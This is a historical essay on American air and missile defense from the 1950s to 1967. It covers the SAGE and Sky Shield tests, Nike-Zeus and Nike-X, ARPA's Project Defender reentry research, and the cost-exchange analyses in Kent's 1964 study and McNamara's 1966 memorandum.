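Lincoln Laboratory tested its ideas on a small version of SAGE around Cape Cod. Between November 1955 and January 1956, 50 B-29 bombers flew mock attacks on Boston over eight tests, and 24 of the 62 fighters sent against them made interceptions. These bombers flew straight toward the city, but later tests used faster B-47 jets that crossed paths and split their formations. By 1957 the laboratory reported that the system could intercept almost 100 percent of the attackers as long as they did not exceed its capacity to direct fighters.

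That condition matters because the attacker decides how many bombers to send. The Cape Cod system could follow 48 aircraft and, in its 1953 form, control 10 interceptions at once. The full system could handle far more, but it would also face a larger raid and an enemy trying to confuse it.

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, tested the full system in three exercises called Sky Shield. American and Canadian authorities grounded civilian aircraft so that American bombers could simulate a Soviet raid. In the first exercise, on September 10, 1960, 310 bombers attacked at high and low altitude over six hours. About 360 fighters flew 1,129 sorties, and their pilots tried to engage a bomber on 730 of them. Missile crews simulated another 402 engagements.

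Sky Shield II, on October 14, 1961, lasted twelve hours and involved about 50 percent more flights. Eight British Vulcan bombers flew above the rest of the attacking force, at 56,000 feet. A fighter detected the first, which umpires counted as shot down, and the other seven flew on to Newfoundland unopposed. B-47s at low altitude dropped chaff, thin metal-coated strips that reflect radar. One B-52 disappeared over the Atlantic with its crew of eight.

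The third exercise, in September 1962, also tested how quickly controllers could clear the skies. Within 72 minutes, they had grounded 319 small jets that were standing in for civilian planes.

NORAD kept the results secret until 1997. According to Smithsonian magazine, nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection, and 40 percent of the aircraft that radars detected later escaped tracking by changing their formation or altitude. If that 40 percent also applied to low-flying bombers, defenders tracked only about 30 in 100 of them long enough to attack. SAGE tracked less than a third of the miles flown within radar coverage, and the chaff forced operators to go back to tracking by hand.

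Overall, NORAD concluded that the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers. The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, an Air National Guard account, gives about the same figure for the second exercise alone. If the defenders had intercepted a quarter of the 310 bombers in the first exercise, more than 230 would have reached their targets.

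General Laurence Kuter, NORAD's commander, objected to treating the exercises as a contest. He said they were meant to train people, and that flight safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted many of the results. The safety rules may have made the defense look worse than it was, but leaving out the explosions probably made it look better, since real bombs would have destroyed radars and telephone lines. The defenders also knew the date in advance, and NORAD admitted that Soviet pilots would fly lower than its own bombers had. This evidence gives little support for a wartime rate well above one in four.

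Johnson (2025) argues in *Operation Sky Shield* that the exercises also exposed the weakness of SAC's own tactics, which still relied on high-altitude formations as in the Second World War. SAC switched to sending bombers singly at low altitude, strengthened its aircraft for low-altitude flight, and canceled designs for new high-altitude bombers. Johnson credits these changes with making the bombers more likely to survive Soviet defenses. The air defense exercises thus contributed to the ability to retaliate, much as missile defense research did by improving American decoys.

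### Missiles arrived before SAGE was finished

The first SAGE direction center opened in New Jersey on July 1, 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union had tested its ICBM. SAGE could neither track nor stop ICBMs, and it was vulnerable to them. A Soviet commander with a few dozen reliable missiles could have aimed at all 24 direction centers and sent the bombers in afterward. Planners proposed a set of Super Combat Centers to deal with this, but the United States did not build them. Wainstein and colleagues note that any one of these centers could have taken over the work of the others.

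The expectation of ICBMs revived old doubts about air defense while its costs were rising. By 1960, according to Wainstein and colleagues, cutbacks in bomber warning were "the order of the day", while work on BMEWS and warning satellites was starting. The system's most useful years were over before the government had finished paying for it, but the bomber defenses kept some value. The Soviet Union still had few ICBMs in 1961, and if there had been no defense against aircraft, it could have used old, cheap bombers to attack whatever its missiles missed.

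### The cost and the by-products

Noble puts the cost of the system that Project Charles recommended, the DEW Line and SAGE together, at $2 billion. The final cost was higher. According to Lincoln Laboratory, SAGE alone cost more than the Manhattan Project, which had cost about $2 billion. The network that preceded SAGE, with 85 radar stations and 11 control centers, cost an estimated $116 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. None of these sums includes all the fighters and missiles that the radars were meant to direct. Wainstein and colleagues write that the Defense Department felt "increasingly burdened by the huge costs" of its commitments to continental defense.

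Some of the spending produced technology with civilian uses. The Whirlwind computer first stored data in fragile tubes that failed about every two hours. In 1953 engineers replaced them with magnetic cores, tiny rings that each held one bit, and the average time between memory failures rose to two weeks. IBM sold its first commercial computer with core memory in 1955, and nearly all computers used such memory until the 1970s. The contract for the AN/FSQ-7 computer also helped turn IBM from a maker of business machines into the world's largest computer manufacturer. Ken Olsen, a Lincoln Laboratory engineer, left to found the Digital Equipment Corporation, which made smaller computers popular.

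The programming, like the machines, was new. RAND took on much of it in 1955, and within two years its programming division had 1,000 people, more than the rest of RAND combined. The division became a separate company. Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* describes the system as one of the first wide-area networks and an influence on J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who later promoted the research that led to the internet.

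In 1950, Louis Ridenour, the Air Force's chief scientist, used this kind of benefit to argue for an air defense laboratory. He told MIT's president that it would stimulate the country's small electronics industry, and the growth of computer companies around Boston proved him right. Probably no civilian customer at the time would have paid for a computer that could follow hundreds of moving objects at once.

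Still, by-products are a weak justification for the program as a whole. Jay Forrester, who led the Whirlwind project, began thinking about a new kind of memory in 1947, and his student built the first small array of magnetic cores in October 1950, before Lincoln Laboratory existed. SAGE paid to make the invention reliable and to manufacture it in quantity, so its contribution was to bring core memory into use sooner, by an uncertain number of years.

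Most of the by-products also came from a small part of the budget. Lincoln Laboratory spent a little over $20 million a year in the 1950s, or roughly $150 million over the seven years it led the work on SAGE. Even with IBM's development contracts, that was a modest share of a program that cost more than $2 billion. The government could have paid for the computer research without buying 24 direction centers.

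The stronger argument for the program is that it provided warning. The DEW Line made it much harder for Soviet bombers to catch SAC on the ground by flying over the Arctic, and BMEWS gave alert crews a chance to escape a missile attack. Both systems could do this even if the fighters stopped only one bomber in four, and neither depended on SAGE's most expensive function, guiding fighters to their targets.

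## What did missile defense research find between 1955 and 1967?

In the early 1950s the Army began work on protecting troops in the field from short-range ballistic missiles. In March 1955 it asked Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had designed the Nike anti-aircraft missiles, to study how to defend the United States against long-range ones. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Nike Zeus* (2009), an official history, air defenders in the Second World War had found it acceptable to shoot down 10 to 15 percent of a raid, but the engineers assumed that a defense against nuclear missiles had to shoot down 95 to 100 percent.

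By October 1956, researchers had run 50,000 simulated interceptions on an analog computer and concluded that an interceptor could hit a target moving at 24,000 feet per second. Later tests confirmed this. The harder question over the next decade was whether a defender could intercept many targets at once while an enemy tried to hide the real warheads.

### One interception

The Army named the system Nike-Zeus and started developing it in February 1957. If a Zeus battery had defended Chicago against a single Soviet missile in the mid-1960s, its crew would have had ten to fifteen minutes' warning. A large acquisition radar would have detected the missile at long range and passed its position to a tracking radar, which would have followed the missile with a narrow beam so that a computer could predict the rest of its path.

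The missile's empty fuel tank, scraps of metal and perhaps some decoys would be coasting through space beside the warhead. The defenders therefore had to tell real warheads from decoys and debris, a task engineers call discrimination. The computer would then choose an interception point and launch a Zeus. The engineers doubted that an interceptor could find the target by itself, so another radar would track the Zeus while the computer sent it steering commands. There would be so little time that a human operator could only veto the launch.

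Finally, the Zeus would explode a nuclear warhead near the target. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, explained that the weapon relied on neutrons, which would penetrate the Soviet warhead and heat it until it melted. Neutrons do this only at short range, so one explosion could destroy only a few targets.

### Where Nike-Zeus failed

Discrimination was the most stubborn difficulty, because light decoys fall behind a warhead only once they meet air. An object entering the atmosphere decelerates at a rate of

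a = ρv² / 2β

where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, and β, or beta, its mass divided by its drag area (the frontal area, adjusted for shape). A decoy with a hundredth of a warhead's beta slows down just as hard in air that is a hundredth as dense. Air density halves roughly every three miles of altitude, so the decoy starts to fall behind about 20 miles higher up than the warhead does.

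A radar crew that waits for the atmosphere to slow the decoys can ignore any object that falls behind. But a warhead moving at 24,000 feet per second on a slanting path crosses the last 40 miles of altitude in less than half a minute, and Zeus was too slow to intercept it in that time. McNamara wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a 1966 paper on whether to deploy a missile defense, that the crew had to fire long before the target reentered the atmosphere. The crew would therefore have had to choose targets while the decoys still looked like warheads. Wiesner recalled that the designers tried letting the targets come lower. This worked somewhat better, but Zeus still could not respond fast enough, and nobody could be sure that its own nuclear explosion would not damage the defenses below.

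The radars were a second weakness. Bell's engineers had said that a useful system must engage up to 20 targets per minute. But a mechanically steered radar has to swing a heavy antenna between targets, so each tracking radar could follow only one object at a time. A group of warheads arriving together could overwhelm the battery. The Army also planned to fire three interceptors at each attacking missile, so a battery of 50 would have run out after 16 targets, and any decoy that fooled the radar would have used up three.

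The third weakness was blackout. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the air, and the electrons absorb and bend radar waves, so for a time radar cannot detect objects behind them. An enemy could cause a blackout deliberately by exploding its first warhead early, and the defenders' own interceptors could also cause one. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments Volume II* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991), a history written at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organization that works for the Pentagon, reports that Bell later said it had not considered nuclear effects in designing Zeus because the Army had not specified them. The engineers later doubled the planned frequency of the acquisition radar from 500 to 1,000 megahertz. This would have cut absorption to about a quarter, since absorption falls roughly with the square of the frequency, but the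 Army never built the higher-frequency radar.

### The plan of 1959

The Army wanted to deploy Zeus before most of these problems were solved. Development funding had grown quickly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. By McNamara's account, the project received $12 million over the three fiscal years from 1955 to 1957, and $237 million in 1959 alone. That fall the Army proposed 120 batteries, each with 50 missiles and 16 radars, to defend 35 areas. The first would be ready by fiscal year 1964 and the last by 1969. The Army estimated the investment at $13 to $14 billion, more than a quarter of annual national security spending at the time.

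President Eisenhower declined to start producing the Zeus missile defense system. He told Congress that Zeus was "one of the most difficult undertakings ever attempted by this country", because the system had to detect a missile, compute its course and guide an interceptor to it within minutes. His technical and military advisers wanted careful tests before production began. Eisenhower asked for money for the tests and did not spend the $137 million that Congress had already voted for early production steps. All but one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported him.

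Kennedy inherited the question of whether to deploy Zeus during a publicity campaign for the system. Wiesner remembered full-page advertisements in *Life* and the *Saturday Evening Post* that listed the towns that would profit from Zeus contracts. Kennedy kept a pile of literature on the system in the corner of a room, spent hundreds of hours gathering scientists' views, and wondered aloud how rational people could disagree so much about a technical issue. One reason was that supporters and critics could both be right, because a system able to hit a missile, as supporters said Zeus was, might still be unable to stop an attack, as critics said.

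### The tests at Kwajalein

Zeus crews tested the supporters' claim at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, by firing at real Atlas and Titan missiles launched from California. The first attempt, on June 26, 1962, failed. The second, on July 19, is often remembered as the first interception of an ICBM. The IDA history lists it as a success, but the Missile Defense Agency lists it as a partial success and dates the first full success to December 12. The agency's list covers 13 tests through November 1963, of which nine succeeded, three partly succeeded and one failed.

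This is a respectable record. If each interceptor succeeds seven times in ten and failures are independent, at least one of three interceptors fired at the same target will succeed about 97 percent of the time. That would have met Bell's original standard of 95 percent.

The July test, however, did not include the conditions under which Zeus was likely to fail. The crew faced only one Atlas, so the radars did not have to track many objects at once, and no nuclear explosion disturbed the air. Crews also had little practice against sophisticated penetration aids, because hardly any American missile had yet carried them. A good decoy would also invalidate the calculation above, which assumes that interceptors fail independently, because all three could chase the same decoy.

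Before the end of 1962, while the tests were still going on, the Defense Department decided against deployment. IDA thinks the main reason was probably that the system could not handle several warheads at once. McNamara wrote that if the Army had built the system it proposed in 1959, most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was ready. He was arguing against another deployment at the time, but the old radars were indeed of little use in the new designs.

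### Nike-X

In January 1963 the Kennedy administration shifted the work to a new system, Nike-X, which addressed each of Zeus's main faults.

The answer to traffic was the phased-array radar. It has a fixed face covered with thousands of small elements, and engineers steer the beam by adjusting the timing of the signal at each element. To point the beam at an angle θ from straight ahead, each element must transmit slightly later than its neighbor, by

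t = d sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the elements and c the speed of light. If the elements are six inches apart, a beam at 30 degrees needs a delay of about a quarter of a billionth of a second. Nothing has to move except the signals, so the beam can jump between targets about a million times faster than a rotating antenna. One radar could therefore search the sky, track many objects and guide interceptors at nearly the same time.

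Sprint, a short-range interceptor, was the answer to light decoys. It could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds. A warhead travels about 45 miles in that time, so the crew could hold fire until the atmosphere had begun to separate the decoys from the warheads. Sprint was meant to intercept targets at altitudes between 5,000 and 100,000 feet, within 25 miles of the launcher.

Such a short range left most of the country undefended and the cities exposed to fallout from explosions outside the defended areas. The defender also had to decide in advance which cities to protect, so an attacker could see where the Sprints were and concentrate on other targets.

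In 1965 engineers began work on a third element, Spartan, to fill this gap. Spartan was a redesigned Zeus that would reach more than 400 nautical miles from its launcher and intercept warheads at altitudes of up to 280 nautical miles. It would destroy them with X-rays, which travel freely in space and can damage a warhead's surface at a much greater distance than neutrons can melt its core. McNamara expected a lethal range of 5 to 10 miles against hardened warheads and 10 to 100 miles against others. With about a dozen batteries, the Army could partly protect the whole United States, and if their coverage overlapped, it could decide during an attack which targets to protect. Sprint would intercept the warheads that Spartan missed.

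Spartan could also reduce the need to distinguish warheads from decoys, because one explosion might destroy a warhead and all the decoys near it. But an attacker could respond by spacing them farther apart, and light decoys were still convincing above the atmosphere, where Spartan worked.

### What Nike-X left unsolved

In 1966 much of this system was incomplete. Sprint had flown six times, with one complete success, two partial successes and three failures. McNamara blamed the failures mostly on poor quality control. Spartan was still being designed. The engineers planned about 100 test flights from California to Kwajalein between 1969 and 1972. McNamara expected Sprint to reach its design goals, but he listed several problems that even these tests would not resolve.

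No test range could stage a large Soviet attack, so estimates of how the system would perform against hundreds of warheads would have to come from computer simulation.

McNamara expected discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys, to remain an open contest between new devices and counters to them. Atmospheric filtering had helped the defense. To stay level with a warhead deep in the atmosphere, a decoy must have a similar ballistic coefficient (beta), which makes it heavy and uses weight the missile could have given to a real warhead. IDA describes the hard point decoy, an American design meant to resemble a warhead down to low altitudes. It flew in tests, but the Air Force apparently did not adopt it, partly because of its weight and complexity.

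Blackout was manageable for Sprint, which intercepted warheads low in the atmosphere, where the blacked-out region is little larger than the fireball. It was worse for Spartan, which intercepted them higher up, where the region spreads. It spreads most for the low-frequency radars that are cheapest to build for long-range detection. McNamara did not know how many explosions the Soviets would need to blind the American radars, or how much they had learned from their own nuclear tests. The two countries had agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, so American engineers could not test the radars against real explosions there. According to IDA, the Soviet Union had already tested a missile defense amid real nuclear explosions, which the United States never did.

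The software was also difficult because programmers had to write instructions in advance for every situation the system might meet, and the system would have only minutes to work. McNamara cited SAGE as a warning of how hard and expensive this was even against bombers. Production problems could follow too. The Navy had spent about $2 billion on three ship-based anti-aircraft missiles, then another $350 million to correct faults in those it had installed.

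### Project Defender

Alongside Zeus and Nike-X, which were attempts to build a weapon, the government funded a broader research program, Project Defender, to find out what a missile defense would have to deal with. Defender belonged to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Eisenhower administration created in early 1958 after Sputnik. It was ARPA's second large assignment, after space, but apparently its highest priority. Under the directive, ARPA was to look for "technologically advanced defense" against missiles and space vehicles, and leave the development of approved systems to the armed services. ARPA was initially in charge of Zeus as well, but its first director, Roy Johnson, thought Zeus was too close to production for a research agency and gave it back to the Army.

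ARPA also served a political purpose. Van Atta and colleagues write that the White House wanted an "honest broker" between the Air Force, which built offensive missiles, and the Army, which hoped to shoot down enemy missiles. Each service had a stake in how difficult interception looked. The Air Force had run its own missile defense project, Wizard, until January 1958, when the Secretary of Defense gave the active defense mission to the Army.

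Defender covered many subjects, including phased-array radars, lasers, particle beams, pellets that might destroy a warhead by hitting it, and the chemistry of hot gas around a reentering object. A panel of scientists had warned that much about reentry was unknown, including the behavior of individual atoms and molecules, and that nuclear explosions would complicate it further. ARPA therefore took part in the high-altitude nuclear tests of 1958 and 1962. Scientists measured how much the explosions weakened radio waves, and their results shaped the design of the Nike-X radars. In 1965, an ARPA-funded study of radar blackout played a decisive role in the choice of frequencies.

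BAMBI, short for Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept, was an Air Force idea that passed to ARPA. Satellites would carry interceptors and fire them at Soviet missiles whose engines were still burning. At that stage a missile is large, hot and relatively slow, and it has not yet released any decoys, so BAMBI would avoid the worst problem of Nike-Zeus. But satellites do not stay over one place. An interceptor that could travel 500 miles before the missile's engines stopped would cover a circle of about 785,000 square miles, or 1/250 of the Earth's surface. The United States would therefore need about 250 evenly spread satellites to keep an average of one within reach of any given launch site. Orbits that favored Soviet latitudes would lower the number. But if the Soviets launched 50 missiles together from one region, the defender would need some 50 times as many interceptors, most of them over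 the wrong part of the world. ARPA studied satellite-based defenses and did not endorse them.

ARPA had more success with HIBEX, a small rocket for defending missile silos and other hard targets. Defenders of these targets could wait even longer than a Sprint crew before firing. In tests, HIBEX burned for just over a second, reached about 8,400 feet per second and accelerated at more than 360 times the force of gravity. Six of its seven flights succeeded, and the project cost about $25 million. IDA cautions against comparing HIBEX directly with Sprint, because Sprint had to meet the demands of mass production.

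Cornell University wanted a 1,000-foot antenna to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the air. Because missiles fly through the ionosphere, ARPA paid for the antenna through Defender. It opened at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, in 1963. Few of ARPA's missile projects used it, but astronomers used it to study planets and distant stars, and NASA used its radar measurements to help choose landing sites on the Moon.

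### Measuring reentry

The largest part of Defender was PRESS, the Pacific Range Electromagnetic Systems Studies. Its purpose was to record how warheads, decoys and debris appear on radar, optical and infrared sensors as they come down.

Early observers near Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, generally saw American test warheads from the side, but a defender sees an attacking warhead nearly head-on. ARPA equipped a ship that could move to the right position, and in 1961 the ship made ARPA's first measurements of American ICBMs reentering. It also had the advantage of carrying radar, optical and infrared instruments on one stabilized platform.

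ARPA set up PRESS in the fall of 1959 on Roi-Namur, an island in the Kwajalein atoll, to observe the same flights as the Zeus crews. Lincoln Laboratory ran the program. The main instrument was TRADEX, a precise tracking radar that the Radio Corporation of America built for ARPA. It began operating in April 1962 and tracked its first ICBM in June. The scientists at first analyzed the data on the island, but preparing for the next flight took so much of their time that they began sending the data home by air mail.

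They were looking for a feature, or a combination of features, that would separate a warhead from everything else. Deceleration was the obvious candidate. Others were flickering in the radar echo as an object tumbled, the Doppler shift of the echo, and light from the wake of hot gas. Lincoln later proposed a radar that could show an object's shape. The smallest detail that a radar can resolve along its line of sight is

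ΔR = c / 2B

where B is the range of frequencies in its pulse. The new radar, ALCOR, had a range of 500 megahertz, which gives a resolution of about one foot, fine enough to show the structure of a warhead and its wake.

ARPA spent about $200 million on PRESS. Its measurements confirmed that telling warheads from decoys was difficult in space and that the atmosphere made it easier, the principle on which Nike-X depended. By the early 1970s some scientists were confident that they could model reentry successfully. Bell's engineers were more skeptical, especially about applying the models to Soviet warheads.

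### The same data for offense and defense

Defender's most instructive result was that research on stopping missiles also helped missiles get through. Engineers designing a defense need to know which features distinguish a warhead from a decoy, and engineers designing decoys need the same information so they can copy or hide those features. For example, if TRADEX showed that a warhead left a longer trail of charged gas than a decoy, a defender could look for the longer trail and a decoy designer could look for a material that produced one.

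The Pentagon had already counted on this benefit in its April 1961 review, and a decision by its research director, Herbert York, had helped to secure it. The Army wanted to test Zeus against its own shorter-range missiles, launched from Johnston Island with extra rockets to speed up their descent. The Air Force may have been reluctant to provide its warheads as targets. York ruled in early 1960 that only real ICBM warheads would go to Kwajalein, as Van Atta and colleagues recount. Both services then got data from each Air Force test flight, and they met regularly with ARPA and Lincoln Laboratory to discuss it.

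In late 1961 the Pentagon also asked ARPA to study how well American missiles could penetrate a Soviet defense. IDA concludes that the PRESS effort seems to have given priority to this offensive problem from about the time Nike-X replaced Zeus. ALTAIR, a second large radar on Roi-Namur, was there mainly to imitate Soviet radars, so that Americans could see their own warheads roughly as a Soviet crew would.

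The data probably helped the American offense more than the American defense, because the warheads that fell at Kwajalein were American. Designers who wanted to disguise those warheads could measure them directly and had to guess only what Soviet radars could do. Bell's engineers, who worked on the defense, had to infer from American warheads how Soviet ones would look on radar. They complained that they lacked radar data on Soviet warheads, though they believed the United States could have collected it.

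ARPA's own penetration aids mattered less than its measurements. ARPA spent about $25 million on these aids up to 1968, and two former participants in the Air Force program could not recall that any had a major effect. The Air Force's move from blunt warheads to slender cones in the early 1960s may have done more. It made the change mainly for accuracy, since a cone has a higher ballistic coefficient (beta) and the air disturbs its path less. A cone also reflects less radar energy back toward the defender, and planners seem to have thought this was enough protection against the Soviet defenses they expected.

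### Decoys or more warheads

In 1965 the Pentagon commissioned the Pen X study to compare penetration aids with multiple warheads. IDA carried out the six-month study with ARPA funding. The study group found several advantages in MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile and aim each at its own target, but thought a mixture of MIRVs and penetration aids would be useful in many circumstances. IDA considers the study one of several influences on the decision to deploy MIRVs.

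The case for real warheads rested partly on what a defender might learn. Let W be the number of warheads in an attack, D the number of decoys and I the number of interceptors, and suppose that every interceptor destroys the object it is aimed at. If the defender can't tell warheads from decoys, the number of warheads that get through is on average

W × (1 − I / (W + D))

as long as there are more objects than interceptors. With 50 warheads, 450 decoys and 100 interceptors, 40 warheads get through. If the defender then discovers how to recognize the decoys, none do. An attacker with 200 warheads and no decoys gets 100 through in either case. Pentagon officials increasingly preferred this kind of saturation in the mid-1960s, because an advance in discrimination that they did not know about could ruin a plan that relied on decoys.

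The government spent heavily on getting missiles through defenses as well as on the defenses themselves. McNamara told President Johnson in 1966 that the United States would have spent about $4 billion on missile defense research by the end of the fiscal year, counting Zeus, Nike-X and Defender. Over the previous five or six years it had also spent about $1.2 billion on penetration aids, compared with $38 million in all the years through 1961. McNamara credited the two efforts together with giving the country the means to overcome any defense the Soviet Union was likely to build in the foreseeable future. He had a motive to be optimistic, since he was arguing that the United States could answer a Soviet defense without building one of its own.

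What Americans knew about the Soviet defense gave him some support. The Soviets were installing interceptors around Moscow that NATO called Galosh, with a design much like that of Zeus. The missile accelerated slowly and seemed meant for interception above the atmosphere, and its guidance radars were mechanically steered. Each site had 16 launchers for two groups of radars, and McNamara questioned whether one group could handle more than eight. American intelligence analysts judged that the system would do well against a small attack by the missiles then in service. They thought that advanced penetration aids could weaken it and that a very heavy attack would defeat it, limits already familiar from Zeus.

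In 1967 John Foster, who then held York's old post, transferred most of Defender to the Army, including the instruments on Roi-Namur. He said the project had largely reached its objectives. Some people at ARPA strongly disagreed and thought much research remained. New reviews of the reentry data still found discrimination difficult against a capable opponent, but they also suggested that a system like Nike-X could cope with the simple decoys China might build. This helped persuade the Defense Department to propose a thin missile defense that year.

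## Was it cheaper to attack than to defend?

A defense that can hit warheads may still be a poor investment if the enemy can add warheads for less than the defender pays to stop them. Analysts compare these costs using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of countering an addition to the attack divided by the attacker's cost of making it. A ratio above one favors the attacker.

In its simplest form, the ratio is

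R = (n × m × c) / A

where n is the number of interceptors the defender fires at each object, m the number of objects it must engage, c the cost of one interceptor, and A what the attacker pays for the missile and everything on it.

Suppose a missile with one warhead costs $10 million, and the defender fires two interceptors at it that cost $3 million each. The defender spends $6 million, so the ratio of defense cost to attack cost is 0.6. If the attacker adds four decoys at $0.5 million each, and a radar crew can't tell them from the warhead, the missile costs $12 million. The defender then needs ten interceptors, which cost $30 million, and the ratio rises to 2.5. The decoys add $2 million to the attacker's cost and $24 million to the defender's.

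The formula leaves out the radars, which a defender must buy before any interceptor is useful. It also ignores the weight of the decoys, which leaves less room for warheads.

### When the attacker picks the target

The formula assumes that any interceptor can reach any incoming missile, but the Sprint's range was too short for that. Suppose ten cities each have their own interceptors and the attacker buys one more missile. It could hit any of the ten, so a defender who wants to keep them all as safe as before must add two interceptors at every city. The defender spends $60 million to the attacker's $10 million, which raises the ratio from 0.6 to 6, or from 2.5 to 25 if the missile carries the four decoys. Spartan's longer range would have avoided part of this problem.

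A defender can also accept that a determined enemy will destroy any given city, but make the enemy use many missiles to do so. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, built this idea into the Pentagon's first thorough study of the costs of defense.

### Kent's study of 1964

Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering, asked Kent to compare every means of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack, including offensive weapons, air and missile defenses, warning systems and shelters. The work took him most of a year. Three RAND colleagues describe it in the introduction to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008), and summarize his main conclusion as a general rule that however much the United States spent on measures to limit damage, the Soviet Union could overwhelm those measures with a larger attack for less money.

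The study itself, *Damage Limiting* (1964), supports a more conditional answer. It describes a hypothetical war in 1970, when the United States was projected to have 210 million people. Soviet missiles carrying about five megatons each strike American cities, while another 5,000 megatons fall on military targets. Kent looked for the mix of measures that would save the most for a given budget.

Fallout shelters came first. They do little against blast, but their walls protect people from radiation while the radioactive dust outside decays. The government could provide 230 million spaces that cut the radiation dose to about a thirty-fifth of the dose outside, for $5.8 billion. In an attack with 400 missiles, the shelters would raise the share of Americans who survived from 30 to 52 percent, saving about 46 million people at roughly $125 per person.

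Blast shelters were much less cost-effective. Spending another $10.4 billion on stronger shelters in the 22 largest urban areas saved only 6 percent more of the population. Missile defense saved about as many people for the same money and also protected factories, so Kent put the money there once everyone had a fallout shelter.

| Total spending (billions) | What it buys | Population surviving 400 missiles | Industry surviving |
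|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing | 30% | 37% |
| $5.8 | Fallout shelters for everyone | 52% | 37% |
| $15.1 | Shelters, plus active defense of 15 urban areas | 58% | 45% |
| $23.2 | Shelters, plus active defense of 30 areas | 62% | 50% |
| $35.9 | Shelters, plus active defense of 60 areas | 66% | 57% |

Active defense here includes anti-aircraft missiles as well as missile interceptors. Kent put both in the same places because the Soviets could otherwise have sent bombers against cities that had only interceptors, or missiles against cities that had only anti-aircraft defenses. The anti-aircraft missiles added only 5 to 10 percent to the cost of the missile defense.

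The gains from active defense are small because Kent assumed that Soviet planners knew where the interceptors were. He gave the most valuable cities the most interceptors, so that each missile fired at a defended city would destroy, on average, the same 0.055 percent of American industry. The attacker would then need about 20 missiles to destroy a city with 1.1 percent of the country's industry. A sensible attacker would destroy smaller, undefended cities first. Against such an attacker, the $15.1 billion program would save about 7 percent of American industry. If the Soviets instead attacked the most valuable cities first, it could save up to 35 percent. Kent thought the actual savings might fall between these two figures.

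The last measure was counterforce, which meant using American missiles to destroy Soviet launch sites. Kent gave each reliable American missile a 60 percent chance of destroying a site, and he expected the Soviets to put three missiles at each one, so a single success would remove all three. In the cheapest mix, the next $6 to $8 billion after the shelters went to Minuteman missiles for this purpose. But American missiles could not hit Soviet submarines at sea or launchers in unknown places. When Kent raised the number of these hidden missiles from 100 to 250, the cost of saving 60 percent of industry rose from $11 billion to $27 billion.

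Kent then compared American and Soviet costs, assuming that the Soviets spent $15 billion on attacking cities. The total ratio in the table divides all American spending on damage limitation by that $15 billion. The incremental ratio is the additional amount the United States would have to spend to offset one more dollar of Soviet spending.

| Population surviving | Industry surviving | Total ratio, three Soviet missiles per site | Total ratio, one per site | Incremental ratio, three per site | Incremental ratio, one per site |
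|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 62% | 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 69% | 60% | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 70% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

The rule in the memoir's introduction is therefore too strong at the lower survival levels. The United States could keep 54 percent of its people alive for less than the Soviets spent, however they arranged their missiles, but 97 million Americans would still die. To save three-quarters of its people, it would have to spend about $50 billion against the Soviets' $15 billion, or $65 billion if the Soviets spread their missiles out.

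### A more hopeful estimate

In March 1964 the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked the armed services for fuller studies, and Brown's office combined the results that September. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) added anti-submarine warfare and long-range fighters to Kent's list. It found that if the Soviets spent as much on attack as the Americans spent on limiting damage, about 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive a Soviet second strike. For Soviet budgets of $6 billion to $49 billion, saving 70 percent of Americans would cost the United States 0.75 to 1.5 times what the Soviets spent, and saving 85 percent would cost 1.2 to 2.2 times what the Soviets spent. The study concluded that the United States could maintain a significant capacity to limit damage "within reasonable costs".

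Because the program combined several measures, a mistake about any one of them would have changed this result fairly little. If missile defense or counterforce cost twice as much as expected, planners could shift money to other measures, and the whole program would cost at most about 25 percent more.

The result depended much more on who fired first. In a Soviet second strike, American missiles have already hit the Soviet launch sites while they were full, leaving only about 22 percent of the Soviet ICBM payload. The analysts also calculated the effect of the Soviets firing everything at American cities first. With a Soviet budget of $49 billion and an American one of $54.5 billion, the share of Americans who survived fell from 80 to 56 percent, a difference of about 50 million people. The favorable ratios therefore assume that the United States attacks Soviet missiles before they launch,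 although American forces were supposed to deter a Soviet first strike.

### McNamara's memorandum

By December 1966, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, and Congress had voted $168 million to prepare for production. McNamara examined two versions for President Johnson. Posture A, roughly what the Joint Chiefs wanted, covered the whole country with Spartans and put Sprints around 25 cities. Posture B kept the same Spartans and put many more Sprints around 50 cities. He estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976.

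| | No Nike-X | Posture A | Posture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spartan interceptors | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Sprint interceptors | 0 | 1,100 | 7,300 |
| Investment (billions) | – | $9.9 | $19.4 |
| Yearly operating cost (millions) | – | $380 | $720 |
| **American deaths if the Soviets strike first (millions)** | | | |
| No Soviet response to Nike-X | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| Soviets add missiles | 100 | 90 | 75 |
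| **American deaths if the United States strikes first (millions)** | | | |
| No Soviet response to Nike-X | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Soviets add missiles | 80 | 75 | 70 |

In these figures, the Soviets respond to Posture A with 200 additional mobile ICBMs and to Posture B with 650, which would cancel most of the benefit. Posture A would save 85 million lives if the Soviets did nothing, an assumption McNamara called "most unrealistic", and 10 million if they responded.

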